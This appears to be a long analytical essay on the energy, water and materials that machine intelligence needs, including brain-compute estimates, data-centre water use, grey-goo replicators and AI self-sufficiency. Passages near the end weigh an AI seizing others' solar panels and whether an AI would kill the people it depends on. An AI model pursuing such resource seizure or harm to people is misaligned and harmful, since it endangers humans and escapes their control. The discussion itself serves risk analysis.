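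*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) compares this approach with several others and draws on consultations with more than 30 experts. One of the other approaches scales up to the whole brain from a part whose job computers can already approximate, such as the retina. Another uses the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit on how much computing it could do. Carlsmith found it plausible that matching the brain takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOPs per second. He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹.

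The range makes an enormous difference to the power required. According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), the H100 can do up to 1.4 × 10¹² FLOPs per joule, which gives these results:

| FLOPs per second needed to match a brain | Power at the H100's best efficiency | Compared with a 20-watt brain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 7 watts | about a third |
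| 10¹⁵ | 700 watts | 36 times |
| 10¹⁷ | 70 kilowatts | 3,600 times |
| 10²¹ | 700 megawatts | 36 million times |

If Carlsmith's middle figure is right, one H100 does about as much arithmetic as a brain. In practice, matching a brain would take more than 700 watts, because programs seldom run a chip at its peak and the rest of the data centre also uses power. Carlsmith also warns that the computer would need enough memory, fast enough access to it, and the right software, which might be very hard to create. His figures estimate how much computing would be enough, but a better method of thinking might need far less.

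### The Landauer limit

Physics sets a minimum energy for ordinary computing, the limit that led Ćirković and Bradbury to expect advanced civilisations to seek out the cold. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

*E* = *k* *T* ln 2

As before, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the temperature in kelvins. At 300 kelvins, a warm room, the minimum is

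1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it held a 0 or a 1. Two possible states become one, which lowers the memory's entropy (roughly, its disorder) by *k* ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, so the memory must release enough heat to raise the entropy of its surroundings by at least as much. Computers constantly erase bits, even when running programs that don't delete anything. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) gives the example of an AND gate, a circuit that outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. When it outputs 0, the output doesn't show which of three possible pairs of inputs went in.

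Today's chips use so much more energy than the limit that a colder location would make little difference. The chip figures below come from *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), and Sandberg reports the synapse figure.

| Operation | Energy in joules | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ | 35,000 to 35 million |
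| Passing one signal across a synapse | 10⁻¹⁴ | about 3 million |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | about 200 million |
| Fetching one bit from main memory | 5 × 10⁻¹² | about 1.7 billion |

A chip uses more energy moving data than calculating with it. Brains keep much of their memory in the same synapses that process signals, so they avoid some of this movement.

A brain is also far from perfectly efficient, though how far depends on what counts as its computation. Its 20 watts would allow at most 6.7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second at body temperature. Sandberg's figure is more than twice as high because he uses too low a value for the minimum energy per erasure. If each FLOP erased several bits, 20 watts would allow about 10²¹ FLOPs a second, and Carlsmith thinks the requirement is unlikely to exceed roughly that rate. Sandberg also considers a simple model in which a neuron loses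 only about one bit each time it fires. By that measure the brain uses tens of billions of times the minimum energy, but he calls this a very weak bound.

Ho and colleagues estimate how efficient chips could become without a radical change of design. CMOS, the standard way of building processors, must use well over the Landauer minimum to store bits reliably, and also needs energy to charge the wires. Their central estimate of the maximum is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, about 200 times better than chips in 2023, but they intend it to be accurate only to within a factor of about ten. It also assumes very low-precision, 4-bit arithmetic, which they say is in line with estimates of the brain's own precision. At that efficiency, 10¹⁵ operations a second would take 0.2 watts, a hundredth of what a brain uses.

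Reversible computing, which keeps enough information to work out its inputs from its outputs, is the only way around the Landauer limit. Sandberg notes that correcting errors would still take energy, and that machines would have to be extremely slow and cold to get the full benefit. Ho and colleagues exclude such designs from their ceiling.

### Whether energy rules out superintelligence

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that a superintelligent machine built from present kinds of chips would need far more power than any country has. They calculate its power by multiplying four numbers:

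*E* × *f* × *G* × *s*

*E* is the power of one brain, estimated at 12 watts. *f* is how many times more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same computation, estimated at 2.7 × 10¹³. *G* is the number of human brains the machine has to match. *s* is the factor by which it has to surpass them, set at 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours.

To surpass one person, a machine would need 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 50 times as much as all human industry uses. To surpass 8 billion people together, it would need 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, or 2 per cent of the Sun's output. On these figures, nobody could build a superintelligent machine without very different technology.

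The result depends almost entirely on *f*. Stiefel and Coggan derive it from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts, and a human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so they scale this up to 2.7 gigawatts. The simulation also ran about 30,000 times slower than a real brain, so they multiply by 30,000 to estimate the power needed to match a brain's speed.

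They use 9 × 10⁸ as the ratio of 2.7 gigawatts to 12 watts, but the ratio is actually 2.25 × 10⁸. Correcting this lowers their estimate of the power needed to surpass one person to about 240 terawatts, still 12 times what industry uses. They would say that even this is too low, because the simulation left out much of what cells do.

A more serious problem is the assumption that a machine as intelligent as a person must do as much computation as a detailed simulation of that person's brain. The same method, applied in reverse, makes brains look extremely inefficient. Suppose a person can multiply two numbers in a minute. Matching an H100's 10¹⁵ operations a second would then take 6 × 10¹⁶ people, whose brains would use over a million billion times as much power as the chip. The ratio is so large because reproducing another system's individual steps is a very inefficient way to get the same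 results, so it doesn't show that chips are that much better than brains.

Sandberg had made this objection seven years earlier, in reply to the physicist Lawrence Krauss. Krauss estimated that a computer with a human mind's capabilities would need more than 10 terawatts, and that engineers would take about 120 years to close the gap with the brain. Sandberg replied that an AI system need not copy the brain's workings. A computer sorts a list of a thousand items in microseconds, whereas a person takes an hour, because a person's general-purpose mind handles each item slowly and separately. A machine designed for a mental task might work directly on the higher-level ideas involved, without the billions of neural firings a brain needs for it.

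Even copying the brain might not require copying all its detail. Sandberg describes a simplified neuron model that needs 13 operations to simulate each millisecond of a neuron's activity, compared with about 1,200 for a more detailed model. He thinks specialised hardware could save another factor of 10 to 100. Stiefel and Coggan accept that leaving out biological detail might save a factor of 1,000, but say this wouldn't solve the problem. Yet it would reduce their estimate of the power a machine would need to surpass one person to just under 1 terawatt, less than the 1.2 terawatts of generating capacity they give for the United States.

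Current AI systems fit Sandberg's argument much better. By Stiefel and Coggan's ratio, a computer would need about 5.4 million MWh to do what a brain does in a minute, or 17 times the energy used to train Grok 4. A chatbot typically uses less than 1 Wh to produce a reply that would take a person several minutes to write. By mid-2026, all the world's AI computing used tens of gigawatts, according to Ostrovsky. If the total was 30 gigawatts, Stiefel and Coggan's lowest estimate for a single superintelligence was more than 30,000 times that.

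They can reply that none of these systems is superintelligent. They expected machines to succeed at limited tasks, including writing text, and refused to count that as equal to human intelligence. A machine that could do everything people can might need much more energy than a chatbot. But they assume in their estimate that machines must spend energy on biological detail whatever they do, and these systems' success at limited tasks is evidence against that.

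The brain runs human intelligence on 20 watts, but a machine that works differently might need less or more. Sandberg's argument therefore doesn't show that machine minds will use little energy.

### Energy per task in 2025 and 2026

According to the most recent estimates, ordinary chatbot replies use little energy and long jobs use much more. Our World in Data collects the following figures. The last column shows how long the same energy would sustain a person who uses 100 watts.

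| Request | Electricity | Equivalent time for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Median text prompt to Google's Gemini | 0.24 Wh | 9 seconds |
| Question with 7,500 words of input | 2.5 Wh | 90 seconds |
| Question with 75,000 words of input | 40 Wh | 24 minutes |
| Job for an AI agent that reasons at length | about 50 Wh | 30 minutes |

Google measured the Gemini figure itself. The figure doesn't cover requests for images or video, according to Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025). Ostrovsky gives 0.6 Wh for a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

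Machines already use less energy than people for some of this work. A person takes about five hours to read 75,000 words and uses 500 Wh of food energy, while the machine uses 40 Wh. The agent's figure is harder to judge. It counts only the electricity for the graphics chips, so the whole data centre might use about 125 Wh. The agent would then use less energy than a person only if the job would have taken the person more than an hour and a quarter and nobody had to redo the agent's work.

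Even if a machine uses less energy than a person on the same task, giving it the work adds to total energy use unless the machine also saves energy elsewhere, for instance by making a factory more efficient. The person who hands over the job still eats and heats a house while the machine does it.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the energy AI uses per task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Google says the median Gemini text prompt used 33 times less energy than a year earlier.

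Better chips explain only a small part of the fall in energy per task. Epoch AI finds that the efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by about 40 per cent a year. If energy per task falls tenfold in a year and chips account for a factor of 1.4, better software, smaller models and fuller use of the hardware must account for the remaining factor of about 7.

Better software can do much to reduce the power that machine intelligence uses, as programs that play the game of Go show. Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, estimated that the 2016 version of DeepMind's program AlphaGo used about 164 kilowatts, some 8,000 times as much as a human brain. In 2017 its successor, AlphaGo Zero, played better with roughly a hundredth of the power, running on four of Google's AI chips in a single machine. Both the chips and the program's way of choosing moves had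 improved.

According to Ho and colleagues, the computing that chips do per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000, but only every 2.7 years after that. If the efficiency of AI chips keeps doubling every two years, it will reach the ceiling for CMOS technology, 200 times the 2023 level, in about 2038. Nobody knows of a similar ceiling for software, though a tenfold saving every year can't continue for long.

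### Why cheaper thinking can use more energy

Total energy use is the number of tasks multiplied by the energy each one takes. If energy per task falls to a tenth, the total halves when people ask for five times as many tasks, but doubles when they ask for twenty times as many. Van de Graaf expects the second outcome, known as the Jevons paradox, in AI.

AI demand has grown faster than efficiency so far. The IEA reports that AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025, even though energy per task was falling at least tenfold a year. The number of active users tripled, and many people moved to heavier tasks. The IEA says that making video, reasoning at length or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than simple text. If all of the electricity had gone on tasks of the same kind, the number of tasks would have had to grow about fifteenfold,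 or about fivefold per user. These figures are rough because data centres also use electricity to train models.

Chip sales show the same pattern. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year. With efficiency improving 1.4-fold a year, the electrical power needed to run each quarter's chips would grow about 1.8-fold a year.

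Most of the growth in electricity use comes from buyers spending more on chips, because they expect the extra computing to be worth the money. According to Epoch AI, the performance of AI chips per dollar rose by about 49 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025. A buyer who spent the same amount every year would get about 49 per cent more computing each year. If the chips' energy efficiency improved by 40 per cent a year, running them would take only about 6 per cent more power.

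Efficiency reduces total use when people want only a limited amount of something. LED bulbs cut the electricity that American homes use for lighting, because few people wanted ten times as much light. Demand for simple chatbot text might have a similar limit. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) calculates that the electricity data centres now use could generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year. But AI agents can read and act on one another's text without a person reading any of it, so human attention limits their demand much less.

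An AI system with one fixed job would use less energy if it had more efficient chips. But if a system's goal were to prove as many theorems as possible, chips that let it prove ten times as many per joule would make each joule ten times more useful to it, so it would have more reason to buy or take someone else's solar panel.

The energy that human industry uses now could run nearly 30 billion machines that each draw 700 watts and match Carlsmith's middle estimate of a brain's computing power. That is about three and a half machines for every person alive. If each machine drew 0.2 watts, the same energy could run about 100 trillion.

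## Whether machines and organisms draw on the same water and materials

AI's demand for electricity creates demand for metals and for water, which power stations and data centres often evaporate to get rid of heat. People always need fresh water, but a computer's need for it depends on how engineers choose to cool it. Today's chips and our bodies have few important elements in common, though some possible machines would be made of much the same materials as we are.

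### Water taken and water used up

People often speak of water "use" without saying whether the water is returned. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026), a review of 31 studies, distinguishes withdrawal from consumption. Withdrawal is the water a user takes from a river, lake or aquifer, and consumption is the part the user doesn't return. Some power stations withdraw more than 200 litres for every kilowatt-hour (kWh) they generate, but return nearly all of it to the river, slightly warmer. Excluding hydropower, power stations generally consume less than 5 litres per kWh. A farm downstream can use the returned water, but not the water that has evaporated.

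In a conventional data centre, air or liquid carries heat from the chips to a loop of chilled water, and a refrigeration machine passes the heat on to an outdoor loop. There, warm water falls through a cooling tower against a rising stream of air, and some of it evaporates. Evaporating a litre absorbs about 2.4 million joules, and a kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, so removing a kilowatt-hour of heat by evaporation alone takes

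3.6 ÷ 2.4 = 1.5 litres

Most sites average less, because the air also carries off some heat directly and operators can often cool with outdoor air in cold weather. *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* (de Vries-Gao, 2025, *Patterns*) calculates that Google's data centres consumed 1.04 litres of water for each kWh their computers used in 2024. Meta reported 0.19 litres per kWh.

Generating the electricity usually consumes more water than cooling the computers does. De Vries-Gao looked at the local grids that supply Apple's, Google's and Meta's data centres in the United States and estimated an average of 3.4 litres per kWh. Hydropower makes such averages uncertain, because water evaporates from the reservoirs behind dams and there are different ways to count it. Masanet shows that the American figure for hydropower is 84 litres per kWh if all the evaporation is attributed to electricity,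 but 4.3 if what would have evaporated without the dam is subtracted and the rest is split between electricity, irrigation, flood control and the reservoir's other uses.

Chip factories rinse silicon wafers with ultrapure water between steps. De Vries-Gao cites an IEA estimate that making hardware accounted for 47 billion of the 560 billion litres that data centres consumed in 2023, or about 8 per cent. Rinsing mostly dirties water without evaporating it, so a factory can clean and reuse much of it.

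### How AI compares with farms and homes

No large technology company reports how much water its AI systems consume, so de Vries-Gao estimated it from their power demand. He put that demand at 9.4 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and up to 23 gigawatts by the end of 2025. At about 3.8 litres per kWh, including on-site cooling, a full year at those levels would consume 312.5 billion and 764.6 billion litres respectively. Actual consumption for 2025 is probably between the two.

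| Water | Trillion litres a year | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems worldwide, 2025 | 0.3 to 0.8 | Consumption on site and at power stations |
| Bottled water worldwide | 0.4 | Sales |
| Drinking by everyone on Earth | about 7 | Intake, at 2 to 3 litres a day each |
| Indoor use in American homes | about 25 | Intake, most of which goes down the drain |
| Irrigation worldwide | about 1,280 | Consumption |

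The irrigation figure is a 2010 estimate by Stefan Siebert and colleagues. On these numbers, irrigated farms consume at least 1,600 times as much water as AI.

Other estimates are higher. Matthews, Tavoni, You and colleagues calculated in 2025 that AI servers in the United States alone could account for 0.7 to 1.1 trillion litres of water a year between 2024 and 2030. Masanet combined the lowest and highest assumptions in published studies of all American data centres and got totals for 2030 ranging from about 0.4 to 9.7 trillion litres. Even the highest total is less than 1 per cent of the water that irrigation consumes worldwide.

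Water is heavy and expensive to move, so a town with a dry reservoir gets little help from plentiful water elsewhere. Google's data centre in Council Bluffs, Iowa, consumed 3.7 billion litres in 2023. *Position* (2026), a paper on the footprint of open-source AI, gives a figure of 4.9 billion litres for 2024, all of it drinkable. That is about as much as 26,000 average American homes take in for indoor use in a year, at 522 litres a day each. Masanet warns that such comparisons understate a data centre's effect, because homes send most of their water to treatment works, while cooling towers evaporate it.

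Figures for single tasks vary even more. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, reports 0.26 millilitres of water for Google's median text prompt and 45 millilitres for a reply of about 300 words from the French company Mistral. Google counts only water consumed on site. Its median prompt uses 0.24 watt-hours, so at 3.4 litres per kWh the power station would add about 0.8 millilitres, for a total of roughly 1.1. The remaining 40-fold gap must come from differences in the models, the length of the replies and the accounting.

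Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Making AI Less “Thirsty”*, estimated that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could have evaporated 700,000 litres of water in Microsoft's American data centres. Including the water consumed in generating the electricity, they put the total at 5.4 million litres, about what a hectare of irrigated crops consumes in a dry growing season.

### Cooling without evaporation

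A closed cooling loop circulates the same water for years. Masanet calculates that filling the chilled-water loop of a 100-megawatt data centre takes between 0.5 and 1.5 million litres. If the same site evaporated a litre per kWh, it would consume nearly 900 million litres a year. But a data centre with a "closed loop" may still consume a lot of water, because the loop that touches the chips can be closed while the heat escapes through an ordinary cooling tower. Some towers also spray water over the outside of closed pipes.

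A dry cooler blows outdoor air over the pipes, as a car radiator does, and evaporates no water. Dry cooling has usually used more electricity, because air alone cools the pipes less and refrigeration must make up the difference. Suppose it saves 1 litre on site for each kWh of computing but adds 10 per cent to electricity use. If the power station consumes 3.4 litres per kWh, it consumes an extra 0.34 litres, so the switch still saves 0.66. On the most water-intensive grid in de Vries-Gao's data, at about 12 litres per kWh, the power station would consume an extra 1.2 litres, and the switch would increase total water consumption by about 0.2 litres. With solar panels or wind turbines, the switch would save nearly the whole litre.

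Servers that accept cooling water at 45°C, like those Nvidia and Supermicro have announced, could remove most of this trade-off. Masanet says that a dry cooler can supply such water without refrigeration whenever the outdoor air is below about 40°C, which is most of the time in most climates. He compares two published projections for American data centres in 2030. One assumes mostly air-cooled computers and evaporative cooling, with 2.5 litres of water used on site per kWh of computing and 75 per cent extra electricity for cooling and other overheads. The other assumes a large shift to advanced liquid cooling, with 0.22 litres per kWh and 4 per cent extra electricity.

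Machines can also use water that people can't drink. Some data centres pass seawater through a heat exchanger and return it to the sea. Where a design needs fresh water, modern desalination plants can make it from seawater using about 3.5 kWh per cubic metre. AI consumes 3.8 litres of water per kWh of electricity, and desalinating that much would take about 0.013 kWh, or little more than 1 per cent extra. Pumping the water inland would take more electricity.

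A machine that can do without fresh water may still use it, as companies do now, because evaporation is often the cheapest way to cool. But leaving people their water would cost very little, since machines can use dry coolers, which don't evaporate water. People have no such alternative, because on a day hotter than the body they can lose heat only by evaporating sweat.

### The elements in bodies and machines

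Silicon and aluminium make up more than a third of Earth's crust but are almost absent from living bodies. Nearly a quarter of a body is carbon, which makes up only a tiny part of ordinary rock.

| Element | Share of a human body by weight | Share of Earth's crust by weight | Some uses in machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 61% | 47% | Glass, insulation inside chips |
| Carbon | 23% | 0.03% | Plastics, circuit boards |
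| Hydrogen | 10% | 0.1% | Plastics |
| Phosphorus | 0.7% | 0.1% | Batteries, traces in chips |
| Silicon | 0.03% | 28% | Chips, solar cells, glass |
| Aluminium | 0.00001% | 8% | Frames, heat sinks |
| Copper | 0.0001% | 0.006% | Wiring, heat sinks |

All the figures except those for copper come from *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000), which is about machines that would eat living things.

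An AI chip on its mounting is mostly copper. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a paper on a family of Portuguese language models, estimates that its ten training runs used up 307 grams of the copper in their hardware, along with 10 grams of iron, 4.5 grams of tin and 3 grams of silicon, assuming that each graphics chip lasts three years. Most of the copper was in the heat sinks, the metal blocks that draw heat out of the chips. *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (2026) similarly finds that heat sinks and circuit boards account for nearly all the metal depletion caused by making these cards. An adult's body contains about a tenth of a gram of copper, so the ten runs used about as much as 3,000 people contain.

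Solar panels are about three-quarters glass by weight, with aluminium frames, silicon cells and thin silver contacts. Living things don't use these materials as food. Machines and living things generally need different materials, but phosphorus is an exception, because one common type of battery for storing solar power contains phosphate, which farmers also need as fertiliser.

The materials AI needs overlap far more with those in people's other machines than with those in their bodies. Homes, cars and power grids all need copper, as do data centres. Van de Graaf reports IEA projections that data centres could use more than half a million tonnes of copper and 75,000 tonnes of silicon a year by 2030, about 2 per cent of world demand. Their share of gallium demand could exceed a tenth.

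Gallium is more common in the Earth's crust than lead, but it is hard to get because refiners extract it mainly as a by-product of making aluminium, and China does most of the refining. China restricted exports of gallium and germanium in 2023 and has since added other metals. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also lists gold, silver, palladium and tantalum in AI hardware, and these are scarce in the crust as well as on the market.

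The tightest limits on AI hardware are currently in factories. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI-generated video, finds that four chip designers already take nearly all the supply of high-speed memory and of advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processors into one unit. New plants take years to build. In the study's mass-adoption scenario, the volume of AI video grows 60-fold between 2026 and 2030, and the number of chips grows with it.

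### Energy in place of minerals

Desalination uses energy to make fresh water from seawater. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, the ecologist Pueyo (2018) claims much more generally that extremely advanced technology would replace all the separate limits on resources with a single limit on energy. With enough energy, machines could recover minerals scattered through rock and sea, and manufacture substitutes with the same useful properties as biological goods.

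Physics supports this up to a point. The least energy it takes to separate one mole of a substance (a fixed number of atoms) from a dilute mixture is

*E* = *R* *T* ln(1/*x*)

Here *R* is the gas constant, *T* the temperature in kelvins and *x* the share of the mixture's particles that belong to the substance. Because of the logarithm, making the mixture a thousand times more dilute adds only a fixed amount to the minimum. For copper, the minimum is about 0.4 million joules per kilogram from ordinary rock and 0.9 million from seawater. Mining and refining copper from good ore takes roughly 40 million joules per kilogram, so in principle it could be done with far less energy.

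Real methods of extracting copper from seawater also have to handle everything that isn't copper. A litre of seawater contains about a quarter of a microgram of copper, so a kilogram is spread through 4 million cubic metres. Lifting that much water by one metre takes 39 billion joules, about a thousand times the energy now needed to produce a kilogram of copper from ore. Pueyo accepts that recovering scattered elements would take an enormous amount of energy. Filters placed in ocean currents could avoid the pumping, but nobody has made them work cheaply for copper.

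If Pueyo is right, having different bodies from machines protects people from competition less than it seems to. Even if machines and people needed none of the same materials, both could use extra energy to get whatever they lacked, so they would compete for energy. But no single mineral would be worth fighting a war over if a machine could get it elsewhere by using more energy.

Pueyo also warns that most machines depend on minerals whose supply is running down, whereas bodies consist of common elements that nature recycles fairly well. In his thought experiment, superintelligent software runs companies that compete to grow. He thinks scarcity could make intelligent machines so expensive that the companies would keep using people for simple work. The companies might also look for ways to build machines from more sustainable materials or to combine machines with living tissue.

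He makes human bodies sound more self-sufficient than they are. Farmers rely on mined phosphate and on nitrogen fertiliser made mostly with natural gas to feed eight billion people. Using a metal doesn't destroy it, so the copper in a scrapped server could be used again. His warning fits the way people handle metals now better than it fits what is physically possible. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* cites a figure of 53.6 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2019, of which recyclers formally collected only about 17 per cent. Machines that valued their materials would probably recover more.

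### Machines that feed on living matter

Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, considered the "grey goo" scenario, in which microscopic robots break down organisms and use the atoms to build copies of themselves. He called the worldwide version global ecophagy, meaning the eating of the ecosystem. Nobody has built such a robot, and Freitas thought one was very unlikely to appear by accident.

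Nanorobots made largely of diamond-like carbon would threaten life because living matter contains about 700 times as much carbon per kilogram as rock does, and it also contains energy. A cubic metre of working nanorobots would need hundreds of billions of times more power than the natural radioactivity in a cubic metre of rock supplies. Rock contains far more aluminium than living things do, so there would be much less reason for robots made of aluminium oxide to take organisms apart for their atoms.

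Freitas starts with one robot of 70 million atoms. If every robot keeps building copies, their total mass grows as

*M* = *M*₀ × *e*^(*t*/*τ*)

*M*₀ is the mass of the first robot, *t* is the time since it started, and *τ* is the time a robot takes to build its own mass. The robots' total mass would take about 76 times *τ* to grow from 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms to 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, Freitas's estimate of all the carbon in living things. He considers 100 seconds a reasonable value for *τ*, so this growth would take a little over two hours. The fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes to reproduce and can digest only certain foods.

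The robots would take more than three weeks to spread around the world from one place on a wind of 10 metres a second, though releasing them at a million evenly spaced sites would cut this to about 40 minutes. Some of the designs Freitas considers also need much more sulphur than organisms contain. Waiting for it could make copying up to 41 times slower, so that it took three and a half days instead of two hours. A better design could use less sulphur.

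Heat is harder to avoid by design. Freitas assumes that the conversion releases about 100 million joules per kilogram. Even if that figure applies only to the mass of the finished robots, a two-hour conversion would release heat about 90 times as fast as Earth receives it from the sun, destroying the robots along with everything else. He calculates that robots slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need about 20 months to finish. Faster robots would warm it more and be easier to detect, so people who kept watch should have time to respond.

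Freitas's figures also suggest that the robots would run short of energy. A kilogram of living matter yields about 10 million joules and enough carbon for 0.23 kilograms of robot, which would take 23 million joules to build. He acknowledges that chemical energy alone might not be enough. The robots could get the rest from sunlight, but robots that can run on sunlight don't need to consume living things for fuel.

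Organisms are also not the only source of carbon. In Freitas's table, coal holds at least nine times as much carbon as all living things, and carbonate rocks hold about 9,000 times as much. In 2018 Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated that life contains only half as much carbon as Freitas assumed. The carbon in organisms is the easiest to reach because they are on the surface, where oxygen is plentiful. A machine with enough time could dig up coal or take carbon dioxide from the air, but plants need that carbon dioxide, so taking too much would starve them.

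Early detection helps only if someone has a defence ready. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later survey of self-copying machines, repeats Freitas's conclusion that effective defences should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop. *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, a post to an online mailing list, objects that nanotechnology would first produce better versions of familiar weapons, including mass-produced nuclear bombs, and that people would have to survive those before they had to worry about robots consuming the forests.

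### Computing and manufacturing with living cells

A machine that computes with living neurons needs food and clean water, as a person does. Each unit of Cortical Labs' device has about 800,000 neurons, and the company has said that a rack of 30 units draws 850 to 1,000 watts, or around 30 watts per unit. A human brain runs 86 billion neurons on 20 watts. At that rate, the neurons in one unit would use about 0.0002 watts, so nearly all the power goes to the electronics and to keeping the cells alive.

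Larger cultures could spread that overhead across more neurons, but they would also need more food. If engineers grew a billion brain-sized cultures, each using 20 watts, the cells would take in as much food energy as 200 million people. Unless engineers made the sugar without crops, the machines would compete with people for harvests. They would also depend on healthy farms and rivers.

Manufacturers already use engineered organisms. Human insulin made by genetically modified bacteria has been on sale since 1982, and in 2009 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used modified viruses to assemble battery electrodes. Such organisms can make complicated materials at mild temperatures, without the furnaces that silicon requires, but most industrial microbes eat sugar or starch. Yeast turns more than a third of the American maize crop into ethanol, most of which cars burn.

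How much the microbes draw on people's food supply depends on what they eat. LanzaTech uses bacteria that make ethanol from carbon monoxide in the exhaust of steel mills. Factories using such bacteria could run without crops, though the bacteria would still need water, nitrogen and phosphorus.

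## Whether machines could keep running without people

Computers need people to dig the ore, build the chips, repair the power lines and guard the data centres. Bacteria that live on steel-mill exhaust are similarly dependent, because they can do without crops but not without the people who run the mill. An AI system that killed the people it depends on would lose the work that keeps it running. This argument is reassuring because it holds even if the AI cares about nobody.

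The argument that an AI would spare people because it needs them to keep running assumes that the AI wants to keep running and knows what it needs. An AI system that could finish its task in a week would have no use for next year's chips, and one that underestimated how much it needed people could destroy them and itself.

Some of the support would also fail much sooner than the rest. A data centre's backup generators usually hold fuel for a day or two. Most power stations would stop within days if nobody delivered fuel or dealt with faults, though some solar panels might work for years. Chips last longer. In 2024 Meta reported 220 faults in chips or their memory during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, or about 9 per cent a year. Even if every fault destroyed a chip, half the chips would still work after seven years at that rate. An AI system with its own solar panels and some capable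 robots could therefore survive for years without a chip factory, but not indefinitely.

### From quartz to data centre

The H100 shows how much of the work people still do.

| Stage | What machines do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and smelting | Dig and crush quartz, then heat it with carbon to make silicon | Blast rock, drive trucks, tend and reline furnaces |
| Making wafers | Purify the silicon, grow it into a crystal and slice it | Load furnaces, inspect crystals, fix equipment |
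| Making the chip | Carry wafers between tools and print the circuits | Install, adjust and repair the tools |
| Packaging | Join the processor to its memory | Supervise the line and trace faults |
| Building the server | Place small components on circuit boards | Fit heat sinks, connect cables, test the result |
| Running the data centre | Run programs and control the cooling | Put up the building, wire it, replace failed parts, guard the site |
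| Supplying electricity | Generate power and balance the grid | Maintain power stations, mend lines after storms |

The table leaves out the equipment used to make these machines. Lithography tools that ASML builds in the Netherlands from more than 100,000 parts print the finest patterns on an H100. Crystal growers melt silicon in crucibles of exceptionally pure quartz, much of it from Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Hurricane Helene stopped the mines there in September 2024, and they couldn't recover until repair crews restored roads and power.

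In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate how long this dependence will last. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, and Lee is a journalist who has written a lot about robots. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, but she doesn't know of anyone who has mapped the whole supply chain and counted. Lee points out that these people can't all live in one place, because if a chip needs something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do what the machines there can't.

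Much of what these workers know is not in any manual. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error.

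### The last few per cent of parts

A machine system is self-sufficient if it can mine its own materials and make, power and repair all its own parts without human labour. Cotra's test in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, is whether AI systems could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if everyone suddenly died. She adds that they would have to find new sources of materials as old ones ran out, and cope with heat and pollution from their own industry.

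In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group tried to design a self-copying factory for the Moon (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982, in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*). A 100-ton "seed" would land with robots that dug up lunar soil. A chemical plant would extract the useful elements, workshops would turn them into parts, and more robots would assemble the parts under a roof of solar cells. The group wanted the factory to make another 100 tons of its own components each year.

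The group noted that self-copying is easy if someone else supplies complicated enough parts. A robot that only has to insert a fuse into another finished robot can "reproduce" in seconds, while a factory that starts from raw soil has a much harder job. Freitas and Zachary (1981), in a conference paper on the lunar design, divide the problem into matter, energy and information: the factory has to make every part, power the work and control it. It also has to make enough of each part quickly enough. *Are self replicating machines feasible* extends this requirement to every tool needed to make those parts.

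Because tools need other tools, the list of parts grows as designers try to complete it. Suppose a factory starts with *N* kinds of part, and each kind requires *m* new kinds on average to make it. Those new kinds each require *m* more, and so on. If *m* is less than 1, the complete list has

*N* + *Nm* + *Nm*² + … = *N* / (1 − *m*)

kinds of part. With 1,000 kinds at the start, the total is 2,000 if *m* is 0.5 and 10,000 if *m* is 0.9. If *m* is 1 or more, the list never ends and the factory can't become self-sufficient.

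Rare ingredients are another obstacle. The study group calculated how many kilograms of soil the factory would have to process to get enough of an element for each kilogram of new factory:

*R* = *O* / (*E* × *I*)

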